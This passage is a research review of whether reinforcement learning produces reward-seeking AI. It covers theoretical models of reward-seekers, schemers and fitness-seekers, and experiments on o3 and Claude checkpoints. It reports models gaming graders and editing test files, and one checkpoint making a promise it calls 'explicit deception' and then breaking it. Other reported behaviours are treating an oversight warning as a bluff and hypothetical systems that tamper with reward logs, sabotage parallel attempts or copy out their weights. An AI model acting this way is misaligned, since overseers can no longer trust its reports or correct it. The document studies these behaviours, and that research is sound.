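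### Policies that learn from reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn no model of the world. Gwern regards this class of agents as narrow and largely obsolete, and says it includes neither humans nor language models. Developers do use policy-gradient algorithms on language models, so his objection depends on whether the trained model does more than the algorithm that trained it. Gwern argues that it can, and that Turner's claim fails even for the methods named in the note.

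In Gwern's example, a system chooses between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network trained without any input learns to pull it. If the levers then swap roles, the network keeps pulling the left one, because it has learned only an action and receives no information about rewards. The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, with the levers swapping often during training. After training ends and its parameters are frozen, this second network responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching to the other.

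The trained network behaves roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the odds that the levers have just swapped start at 1 to 1,000. Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. After five failures they are 1,024 to 1,000, so the network should switch. If a sign showed which lever was good, a network trained with such signs could learn to read them and switch before any failures.

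The training algorithm contains no plan, no model of levers and no goal of getting reward, yet it has produced a policy that infers where reward comes from and goes there. Such algorithms can therefore produce more than habits. But the levers are part of the task, and the network has never had an opportunity to get reward without pulling one, so the example doesn't show that it would pass Turner's test for a reward optimizer.

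Cohen's reply to Turner relies on a similar ability in a much more capable system. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* recounts that he asked critics on Twitter how an agent could play the unfamiliar video games in his example well without testing ideas about where reward comes from. They answered that, like people, it would start with some idea of what counts as success in a game and revise it while playing. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, finding out what causes success and then doing it is the same as deliberately optimising reward.

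Cohen's critics could accept this for games but deny that the agent would behave the same way elsewhere. Cohen expects the strategy to spread, because an agent that has found it useful for mastering new settings should at least consider it in others, and would find that it works there too. He thinks Turner's side has shown only that an agent will consider the distal hypothesis, that reward tracks the state of the world, and has wrongly assumed that the agent will consider no other hypothesis.

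The games do show that a broadly capable learner needs to reason about the source of its score. Whether it will pursue the office camera's score depends partly on whether it sees that score. Cohen's agent observes its rewards as it plays. A language model in training usually doesn't. The algorithm uses the reward to change the model's parameters, but the reward never appears in the text the model reads. Such a model has to guess what will score well, and it could learn to do so without caring whether its output is ever scored.

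Cohen also disputes Turner's comparison with people. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading because of values they learned through reinforcement, but evolution seems to have built in some desires. Cohen's example is sexual attraction, which many people remember feeling before any experience that could have rewarded it. If some human goals never came from reward, people's indifference to reward is weak evidence about a system that learned all its goals from reward.

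He goes further and wrongly claims that his critics' whole case depends on treating humans as pure reinforcement learners. Turner's description of the policy-gradient update holds however the brain works, and so does the argument that selection can't distinguish motives that always produce the same score.

In a footnote to his essay, Turner imagines offering someone either a pizza with no pleasure from eating it or the pleasure with no pizza. He guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. This is close to his own test for a reward optimizer, so if his guess is right, most people would count as reward optimizers, which is another reason people are an awkward example for him. He notes that pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal. He also expects generally intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward as a secondary value, though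 how strong a secondary value can become is an empirical question.

### What a language model brings to training

In 2022 Turner argued that there is no more reason to expect a new network to think about reward than about the colour of the wall. He was responding to the suggestion that an agent might think "if I put this rubbish away, I will get reward" early in training and have that thought reinforced. In a blue room, he wrote, the agent might equally think "if I put this rubbish away, the wall will be blue", and he saw no reason to consider either possibility.

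In pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, some of which describes reinforcement learning and AIs that crave reward. Turner said in the original essay that he hadn't analysed this case. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that he had failed to see that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward from the start, and that learning from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". If some of the rewarded computations are about reward, his premise that rewarded computations grow stronger counts against his conclusion.

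Turner published a follow-up in December 2025, also on TurnTrout, in which he withdrew the argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early, before a system knows what reward is. He also gave two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. A model may learn from its training data that smart AIs always pursue reward, come to see itself as a smart AI, and act accordingly. Language models have also proved easier to steer than he expected, so someone could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to.

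He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show that a trained system, given the choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The system must not have been instructed to maximise reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. A stricter version of the prediction concerns whether the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning alone, and one way to show that it does would be to find it in a model whose training data included nothing about AI.

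These conditions suit the question of whether a system would seize its reward channel, but they leave out a system that chooses every answer for the score it expects and never interferes with the scoring. Many people would call that reward-seeking too. The follow-up separates both behaviors from reward gaming, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. Turner says that many readers wrongly took such cheating by language models as a refutation of his essay. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) also argues that the label covers different things, but it puts more weight on reward-seekers than Turner does.

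Some readers in the LessWrong discussion of the follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, doubted that the distinction matters. One commenter thought that wanting the task to count as solved and wanting the literal reward would lead to much the same behaviour, except in the rare situations where a system can overwrite the reward number. There may be no such number after training, though another commenter pointed out that a system that keeps learning while in use would still have one. That commenter found it plausible that AIs would care about the literal reward, since many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably.

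A system's statements about its motives won't settle whether it wants reward. Turner notes that a model which writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, imitating something it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for itself. The update after a good score doesn't depend on which explanation is true. Training can strengthen the model's thought about reward if that thought helped produce the answer, but is unlikely to if it made no difference.

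## Which kinds of training favour reward-seeking?

Turner and Christiano disagreed about which motives training strengthens, and the answer may differ between training runs. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to predict it in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Under their model, which resembles natural selection, a motive gains influence over a system to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen that motive.

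They use "motive" loosely, for any pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result, whether that is world peace or a closing bracket after every opening one. The word describes how a system behaves and implies nothing about how the network represents its goals.

### From action to deployment

Their example is a system that writes code. It earns reward by passing test cases and by scoring well with a reward model, a second network that rates its answers. Simplified, the causal graph is a chain:

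action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later effects on the world

The arrow from reward to influence represents the training algorithm, which strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action. Those computations then shape what the system does in deployment. To find out how strongly training favours a motive, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what a competent system with that motive would do, then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the motive's influence.

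Whether training favours some reward-seeking motives depends on what the system can edit. Suppose a system's goal is a high number in the log file that records its rewards. The log is a copy, so editing it doesn't change the reward that the training algorithm uses. If the system can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward, so training strengthens the goal. If it can edit the log, it can raise the number without passing the tests, and training no longer favours that goal. Training a system that can't edit the log could therefore produce one that tampers with the log as soon as it can.

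In the earlier case of 100 training tasks, suppose the two faulty tests reject correct programs. A system that wants what the developers intended then passes 98 times, while others can pass all 100:

- A reward-seeker works out what each test will accept and supplies it.
- A schemer has a long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and wants influence in deployment so that it can pursue that goal. It supplies the same answers because it needs the reward to get through training.
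- A mixture of narrower motives (a "kludge", in the post) might include a liking for correct programs and a separate liking for making failed tests pass.

The reward-seeker aims at a link just before influence in the chain, the schemer at something after influence, and the mixture at several things before reward. Since all of them give the same 100 answers, training doesn't favour one over another, but they could behave very differently in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal, while a mixture might behave much as it did in training.

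The developers could help the intended motive by repairing the two faulty tests. They could also change the instructions to say that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. A system that simply follows instructions would then score 100 as well.

### Which of these systems would tamper?

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by Redwood Research in January 2026, argues that if a system might come to care about reward, it might equally come to care about some other step in the process that selects it. Mallen calls all such systems, including reward-seekers, fitness-seekers. Different kinds of fitness-seekers have different reasons to tamper.

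The classic reward-seeker wants reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used in the training update, it would do so even if its program failed every test and the log showed a low score. It might not try to hide this, since it doesn't care what happens after the episode. Developers could look for such a system with an "honest test". They would offer it real control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. For the test to work, the system has to believe the offer.

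A system might instead want the return on each single action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. When language models get one reward at the end of an episode, as they usually do, the two motives lead to the same behaviour in ordinary work. They could lead to different behaviour when tampering takes several steps. Suppose one action disables a safeguard and a later action seizes control of the rewards. At the later step, the system cares only about the return on its current action, so it has no reason to send any reward back to the earlier step. If it foresees this, it has less reason to disable the safeguard. Mallen is not much reassured by this argument, because the system would give up almost nothing by rewarding the earlier step once it controlled the rewards, and even a slight inclination to do so would be enough.

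An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the AI's behaviour in deployment, and will give up reward to do so. It would decline the offer in an honest test, because accepting would expose it to the developers, who could then remove it. It has a reason to overwrite its reward only if training would then reinforce it and the developers were unlikely to notice. A schemer would act in much the same way, though it might prefer to avoid training altogether, for example by copying its weights to a computer outside the company.

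Some training algorithms could give a system a reason to tamper with rewards other than its own. GRPO, which is common in training language models, compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. If eight attempts all earn 1, none is above average, so the update strengthens none of them. If one attempt could keep its reward of 1 and cut the other seven to 0, the average would fall to 1/8 and its reward would be 7/8 above average. Mallen points out that training would then favour systems that sabotage parallel attempts.

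An agent with a mixture of narrow motives has no general reason to tamper with the channel. Writing an answer to suit a faulty test is reward gaming, because the test still runs as built. The original post also mentions a "wireheader", which cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that happened to accompany success in training, much as people care about feeling happy. It would choose a convincing illusion of success over actual success, so it would presumably welcome a delusion box.

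Developers also select among these systems when they test a model before deployment and retrain it if they dislike the results. Retraining would remove a reward-seeker that takes the bait in an honest test. But if developers keep retraining until the tests come out clean, they may end up with a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust such offers, or with an influence-seeker or schemer that would have passed anyway. This would remove the systems that tamper openly but leave those that tamper when they expect to get away with it. Mallen expects competition to push companies towards this kind of retraining, since they would otherwise have to deploy a visibly misaligned system or fall behind.

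### What decides between equal scores

Mallen and Shlegeris group everything except selection under "implicit priors". One argument favours schemers because possible long-term goals far outnumber the steps in being selected, and nearly all of those goals would lead to scheming. A LessWrong commenter objected, rightly it seems, that counting goals proves nothing without an account of how readily a neural network learns each one.

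Other considerations favour reward-seekers. Unlike a schemer, a reward-seeker doesn't have to work out each time that reward serves a long-term goal. A schemer may also never meet a situation in training where it would do anything except get reward. The part of it that would sometimes refuse reward then does nothing useful and may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker.

Narrow motives need even less computation, but when training introduces a new kind of task, a mixture of them may contain no habit that suits it. If the system still knows what would score well, the update strengthens whichever general motive led it to use that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models, which learn general patterns as well as particular texts because many texts strengthen the same general pattern. But if a company uses only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each might be enough.

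### A toy model of variety

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns the point about novelty into a mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward in a given training environment is then

J = p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts (the reward-seeking skill) and l is the average reward of the others (the local skill).

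Training changes all three. The probability p rises when s is greater than l. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and levels off as it approaches a perfect score. The post uses "learnability" to mean how fast a quantity can change. Progress in one environment may also carry over to others, and the amount can differ for the tendency to reason about reward and for each skill.

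A simple rule with these properties is to move each quantity in the direction that raises J. Expressed as log-odds, which keep p, s and l between 0 and 1, the changes at each update are

change in log-odds of p = a · p(1 − p)(s − l)

change in log-odds of s = b · p · s(1 − s)

change in log-odds of l = c · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

where a, b and c are the learnabilities. The first line has the same form as the update for the robot that could either mop or cover the camera, so a tiny p again means a tiny push. Meanwhile the local skill gets nearly all the practice and closes the gap.

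*Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can still win out over a local skill in a single environment, either because it starts with an advantage that the local skill is slow to overcome or because it starts level and improves faster. Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it transfers well between them and local skills don't.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose reasoning about reward already earns a perfect score in every environment (s = 1), and strengthening the tendency to do it in one environment strengthens it in all of them. Each environment also has its own skill, which starts at 0.5 and is useless elsewhere. Let a and c be 1. The model initially reasons about reward in one attempt in 1,000, and the environments share a fixed budget of 2,500 updates equally.

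| Environments | Updates in each | Local skill at the end | Attempts that are reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | almost 1 | 1 in 991 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.996 | 1 in 935 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.95 | 1 in 611 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 98% |

With one environment, the local skill soon becomes nearly perfect, so reasoning about reward can improve performance only slightly. With 1,000 environments, each local skill gets at most a few updates, while the tendency to reason about reward, which is shared across environments, gets all 2,500.

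The jump in the last row follows from the first update rule. While p is small, each update reduces 1/p by roughly the gap s − l. Reducing 1/p from 1,000 to 500 barely changes the model's behaviour, because p rises only from 0.001 to 0.002, but the next reduction of 500 changes it completely. A developer who tracked only how often the model reasoned about reward would see almost no change for most of the run.

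The same calculation shows that varying the environments can increase reward-seeking only up to a limit. The gap is never more than 0.5 here, so a budget of 1,500 updates can reduce 1/p by at most 750. Even with a million environments, reward-seeking would rise only to about one attempt in 250.

The starting probability matters as much as the variety. On the budget of 2,500, a model that starts with a one in 100 chance of reward-seeking needs about 20 environments before most of its attempts are reward-seeking, while one that starts at one in 1,000 needs about 800. *Physics of RL* considers longer training, in which the model practises in all the environments in parallel until it stops improving. If training in the small case ran until every local skill reached 0.99, the model would need about 19 environments from a start of one in 100, 180 from one in 1,000 and 1,800 from one in 10,000.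 The post's own simulations show a similar trade-off, with the number of environments needed falling in a roughly straight line as the starting probability rises, when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The post also reports simulations with up to 10,000 different environments, in which learning transferred more to similar environments than to distant ones. The trend held as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skill.

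The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and the second is doubtful. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers very well and has nothing to do with reward. If a model can learn to read a specification carefully or to check its own work, varied training will also favour those habits, and reward-seeking may then have no advantage. The post itself notes that its equations apply equally well to other general patterns, such as power-seeking.

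The model also simplifies in the other direction by keeping the two skills separate, although someone who has learned to program can use that knowledge to satisfy a grader. The post acknowledges that reward-seeking would be easier to reach if local skill improved the reward-seeking attempts. It proposes testing the whole scheme on small language models, where researchers could set the skill gap and the starting probability. They would train the models first on single environments and then on several.

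Even if the model is right, it predicts only that systems will think about the grader, not that they will tamper with it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a system that sees it could write the expected answers into its program, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. That system is reward-seeking but has done nothing wrong. A commenter on *Physics of RL* asked whether the model distinguishes systems that treat the grading process as fixed from those that treat it as part of the world they can change. It does not, so even if variety in training made reward-seeking common, we would not know how many of the resulting systems would attack the channel.

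### Measuring the pressure

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) presents a more general framework, "Trait Selection Decomposition", for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and these measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test them. Developers who knew which pressure was spreading a misaligned trait could deal with the cause.

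Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the decomposition empirically across different models and training pipelines. Even with measurements of why a trait spread in one run, forecasting the spread of reward-seeking in another still requires estimating how much it helps and how well it transfers.

Evolutionary biologists have long had a tool for this kind of accounting, the Price equation. For a fixed set of possible answers, its simplest form is

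change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, T)

Here T is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when T and w tend to be high together. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers mention the grader. If an update makes those answers 9 per cent more likely on average and the rest 1 per cent less likely, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009, and their frequency rises to 10.9 per cent. If no answer mentions the grader, the covariance is zero and selection can't make such answers more common.

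A trait can covary with reward without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulation of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. Every answer has a hidden quality that alone determines its chance of reward. Some answers also have a trait that is more common among the good ones but doesn't affect reward. By the Price equation, training on those rewards should make the trait more common.

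Thoughts about reward could spread in the same way. If a model tends to mention the grader when it works hard on a problem, its better answers will contain more of these mentions, and training may strengthen the habit even though the hard work earned the reward. A rise in these mentions during training is therefore weaker evidence of a useful reward-seeking strategy than it seems.

### The starting model

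The toy model represents everything a system learned before reinforcement learning with a few starting values. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines those values and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. Under the update rules above, a motive that is already common can get more practice, which improves its skill, earns it more reward and makes it more common still. Two models could undergo identical reinforcement learning and end up with different motives because they were trained on different text beforehand.

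The starting model also determines which motives training can reinforce. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward function can evaluate only the motives that a model tries out. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without trying certain kinds of reward gaming that would have increased their reward. They also describe how a model might try one such trick early, get caught a few times and never try it again, although a subtler version would have received more reward. If such accidents are common, analysing which motives score best will be an unreliable way to predict which ones a model has.

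Developers may be able to use this dependence on the starting point, but it is hard to predict what their changes will do. They could remove information about graders from the training text, so that models begin with less tendency to reason about them. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, would probably remove knowledge of specific training environments but doubts that removing general knowledge is wise. Puria suggests that a model may currently follow automated graders to the letter but pay more attention to what humans mean, because it can tell the two apart. A model that knew less about automated graders might learn literalism as a general habit and apply it to people too.

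Inoculation prompting carries a similar risk. Developers hope that a model that exploits a test with permission will learn to follow instructions, but Puria warns that the training may instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to certain settings. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers does not have the same effect on every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of growing reward-seeking in one experiment, but vigji (2026) did not find the effect when repeating it on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

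### Motives that change after training

A LessWrong moderator praised the behavioural selection model but noted that it omits reflection, which the moderator expected to be one of the main influences on powerful AIs' motives. A system that can think about its own motives may revise them even when no reward is involved. The revisions could also spread, for example through a memory bank shared by many copies of the system.

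Mallen doubts that fitness-seeking would survive this. If a system mostly wants reward now but also cares slightly about the distant future, only the second motive gives it a reason to preserve itself, so that motive seems likelier to dominate over time. He also thinks ideas such as "reward" may apply too poorly outside training to remain central to a more capable system's thinking. A system learns what reward is from episodes that something else grades, and it is unclear what the system would want if it controlled the grading.

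## Do today's models act on what they think the grader rewards?

A model that tries to satisfy its grader will give the same answers as one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Their answers differ only when a model believes that the grader rewards something else. To measure the difference, researchers therefore have to change what the model believes.

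Capable models tend to treat a prompt that states the grader's preference as a test, which makes it hard to tell whether they normally act on what they think the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a transcript in which a model sided with users against a grader because it expected graders to reward siding with users. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, decided to change the models' beliefs through training instead of through the prompt.

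### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A language model wrote thousands of blog posts, internal memos, textbooks and news articles set in a fictional world. In one version of that world, the program that scores code during OpenAI's reinforcement learning favours a certain style. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text. Models learn most of their facts from text in much this way, so the resulting belief is less likely to look planted by a tester. The documents describe only what the grader prefers and never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model could then simply imitate that AI.

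The preferences concerned three style choices in Python code that have no right answer: single or double quotation marks, catching errors or letting the program stop, and building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop.

The first version of the experiment taught each model about one authority at a time, and it failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aimed to please its users could adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users wanted that style too.

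The final version sets the grader, G, against a second authority, D. One copy of the model learns that G prefers a feature f and D prefers its opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

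Suppose a model writes comprehensions 60 per cent of the time by default, and the grader's preference moves that rate by 20 points and the users' by 5. If the effects simply add up, the first copy writes comprehensions 75 per cent of the time (60 + 20 − 5) and the second 45 per cent (60 − 20 + 5), a gap of 30 points. The default rate cancels out, as does any tendency of the documents to bring comprehensions to mind, leaving twice the difference between the two influences. The gap therefore shows which preference influences the model more, and a model influenced strongly and equally by both would have a gap of zero, just like a model influenced by neither.

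Percentage points are misleading near 0 and 100, where a rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, for most comparisons. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent roughly doubles them, so it counts as the larger change.

They compared four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law on coding style, which a coding model should have little reason to follow. For each feature, the sets of documents about the four authorities differed in length by fewer than 500 word fragments out of 10 million, so that each authority got about the same amount of training.

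### Does the gap point to the right authority?

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the team first trained three models to please a chosen authority. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, and put it in a workspace full of documents in which users, the grader and leadership wanted different things. They told it which of the three to serve, kept the attempts in which it obeyed, and had it rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own goal. They then trained it on the rewritten attempts without the instruction.

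On short Python tasks, the gaps for each of these models favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users had opposite preferences about comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model's average gap slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had taken hold least firmly. The trained model had still moved towards users compared with the original. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that changes in the gap between versions of a model are better evidence than the size of any single gap.

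A second check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks, where both models learned to get reward by altering the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

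The synthetic documents never mentioned tests that a model could alter. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why gpt-oss-120b changed its list-building style when its beliefs about the grader changed, so the training seems to have taught it something more general about satisfying graders.

### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 model from the reinforcement learning that made it more capable, before any safety training. The team trained 36 altered versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

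On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero and changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, since stronger beliefs would widen an existing gap but leave a gap of zero unchanged. The team examined this and several other explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

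The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The test was a programming task that required a restricted tool. The model could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

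| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 68 |

In one transcript the researchers picked out, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it used the tool. It made the promise, noted that this was "explicit deception", and used the tool without telling the user.

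The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, gave the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint. A developer who had taught the late checkpoint that graders reward honesty would have seen good results on both tests, but those results might not have lasted once the model concluded that nobody was grading it.

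### Limits of the experiment

Most of the tasks were short programming problems. Højmark and colleagues claim results only for the kinds of task they tested, because a model may closely follow what it thinks the grader rewards on work that resembles its training and hardly do so elsewhere. The rise also comes from a single training run, and vigji didn't find it when repeating the experiment on the open model Olmo 3.

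Models that could state the grader's preference when asked often failed to recall it during complicated tasks, so a small gap may mean only that the model didn't recall the documents. One authority's documents may also be more convincing than another's. This would bias the gap for any one model but can't easily explain a change between checkpoints that learned from the same documents. Further training can also alter a model in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare the altered models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

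Each reported rate comes from one altered copy. When the team retrained a smaller model five times under an earlier recipe, the rates differed by up to 6 points, even though the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 per cent. By that standard, the late checkpoint's 78-point gap is far too large to be noise, but the early checkpoint's 16-point gap exceeds the variation by a much smaller margin.

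The experiment also doesn't show why a model favours the grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that training doesn't change its other goals, like the schemers in Mallen and Shlegeris's model. Either kind of model would follow the grader in every condition. Researchers could distinguish them by varying what a model believes graders can do to it, as well as what it believes they like.

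### What models write about their graders

Models that reason before they answer often mention graders unprompted. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge their character couldn't have.

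During the same o3 run, metagaming increased on tests of alignment and of engineering skill. In the test with the falsified report, it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model speculated about hidden tests and how a program might score its answers. It also developed its own vocabulary for whoever or whatever was judging it, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which made metagaming hard to find by searching for obvious terms.

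But a model can think about what its grader rewards without acting on it. In one test, a model submitted private answers to a survey and could then give a safety board a false copy. During training, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward, but its rate of bad behaviour at the end was close to the rate at the start.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account of the experiment with synthetic documents, describes a very simple test in which a late checkpoint had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and acted on that reasoning by answering 4.

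*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* varies the prompt to test whether the model was just following the most conspicuous hint. The model didn't follow the hint when the number to be raised was called a "cost" or a "loss", but later checkpoints increasingly followed it when the number was called a "score" or a "grade". The late checkpoint worked out a hint written in a deliberately unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, and in some of those cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

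Commenters on that post disagreed about the motive. One argued that a schemer would hardly give itself away over something so trivial, so the result resembles a positive outcome on Mallen's honest test and suggests a model that just wants reward now. Another replied that the model often convinces itself that nobody will catch it or that the developers secretly want it to follow the hint. A schemer might also reason, correctly, that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily over a toy problem. The second commenter seems right that the transcripts aren't enough to determine the motive.

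The finished o3, which had gone through safety training, followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint. That training had an uneven effect on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the share of attempts that showed metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, the share rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. In the test with the falsified report, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons there or had stopped writing down the old ones.

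Reasoning about the grader is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. But counting written mentions may miss many cases. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts and acted to suit it in 39 to 42 per cent, so they sometimes acted to suit it without writing about it.

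### Grader awareness inside the network

Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning about graders in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report released with the model, starts with written examples. In one from early in training, the model was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool and listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic comments that the model at this stage seemed to care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such explicit reasoning in the finished model.

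The researchers then examined activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. A tool called a natural language autoencoder turned these activations into short descriptions, and another model judged whether any description concerned a grader. In about 5 per cent of the episodes, the model seemed to be aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its own writing mentioned. In 0.5 per cent of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading, it seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, partly because the descriptions can be wrong.

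Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one network, goes further by testing whether this awareness affects behaviour. The tests used a somewhat different version of the network from the one Anthropic released. Awareness was most common in coding environments where a model acting as grader seemed easy to exploit, and it increased there during training. Most of this awareness was a passive belief that somebody would grade the work.

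To see how awareness of being graded affected the model, the researchers recorded its activations after a phrase about an assistant writing code, and again after a version in which the assistant also knew that it would be graded. The difference gave them a direction in the network that represented being graded. When they suppressed that direction, the model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct less, and announced less often that it had followed the user's instructions. Graders seem to have encouraged all three habits. The model's reward also fell, but its solutions to the programming problems stayed much the same.

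This is causal evidence that thinking about the grader changes what a current model does, even if only in how it presents its work. It differs from the o3 result because the researchers suppressed the thought of a grader rather than changing what the model believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore class Anthropic's findings as grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

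Anthropic found little grader awareness when its staff used the model for coding. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and reward fell, but awareness declined only modestly. Other cues must therefore also affect which style the model uses.

### Satisfying a grader and controlling it

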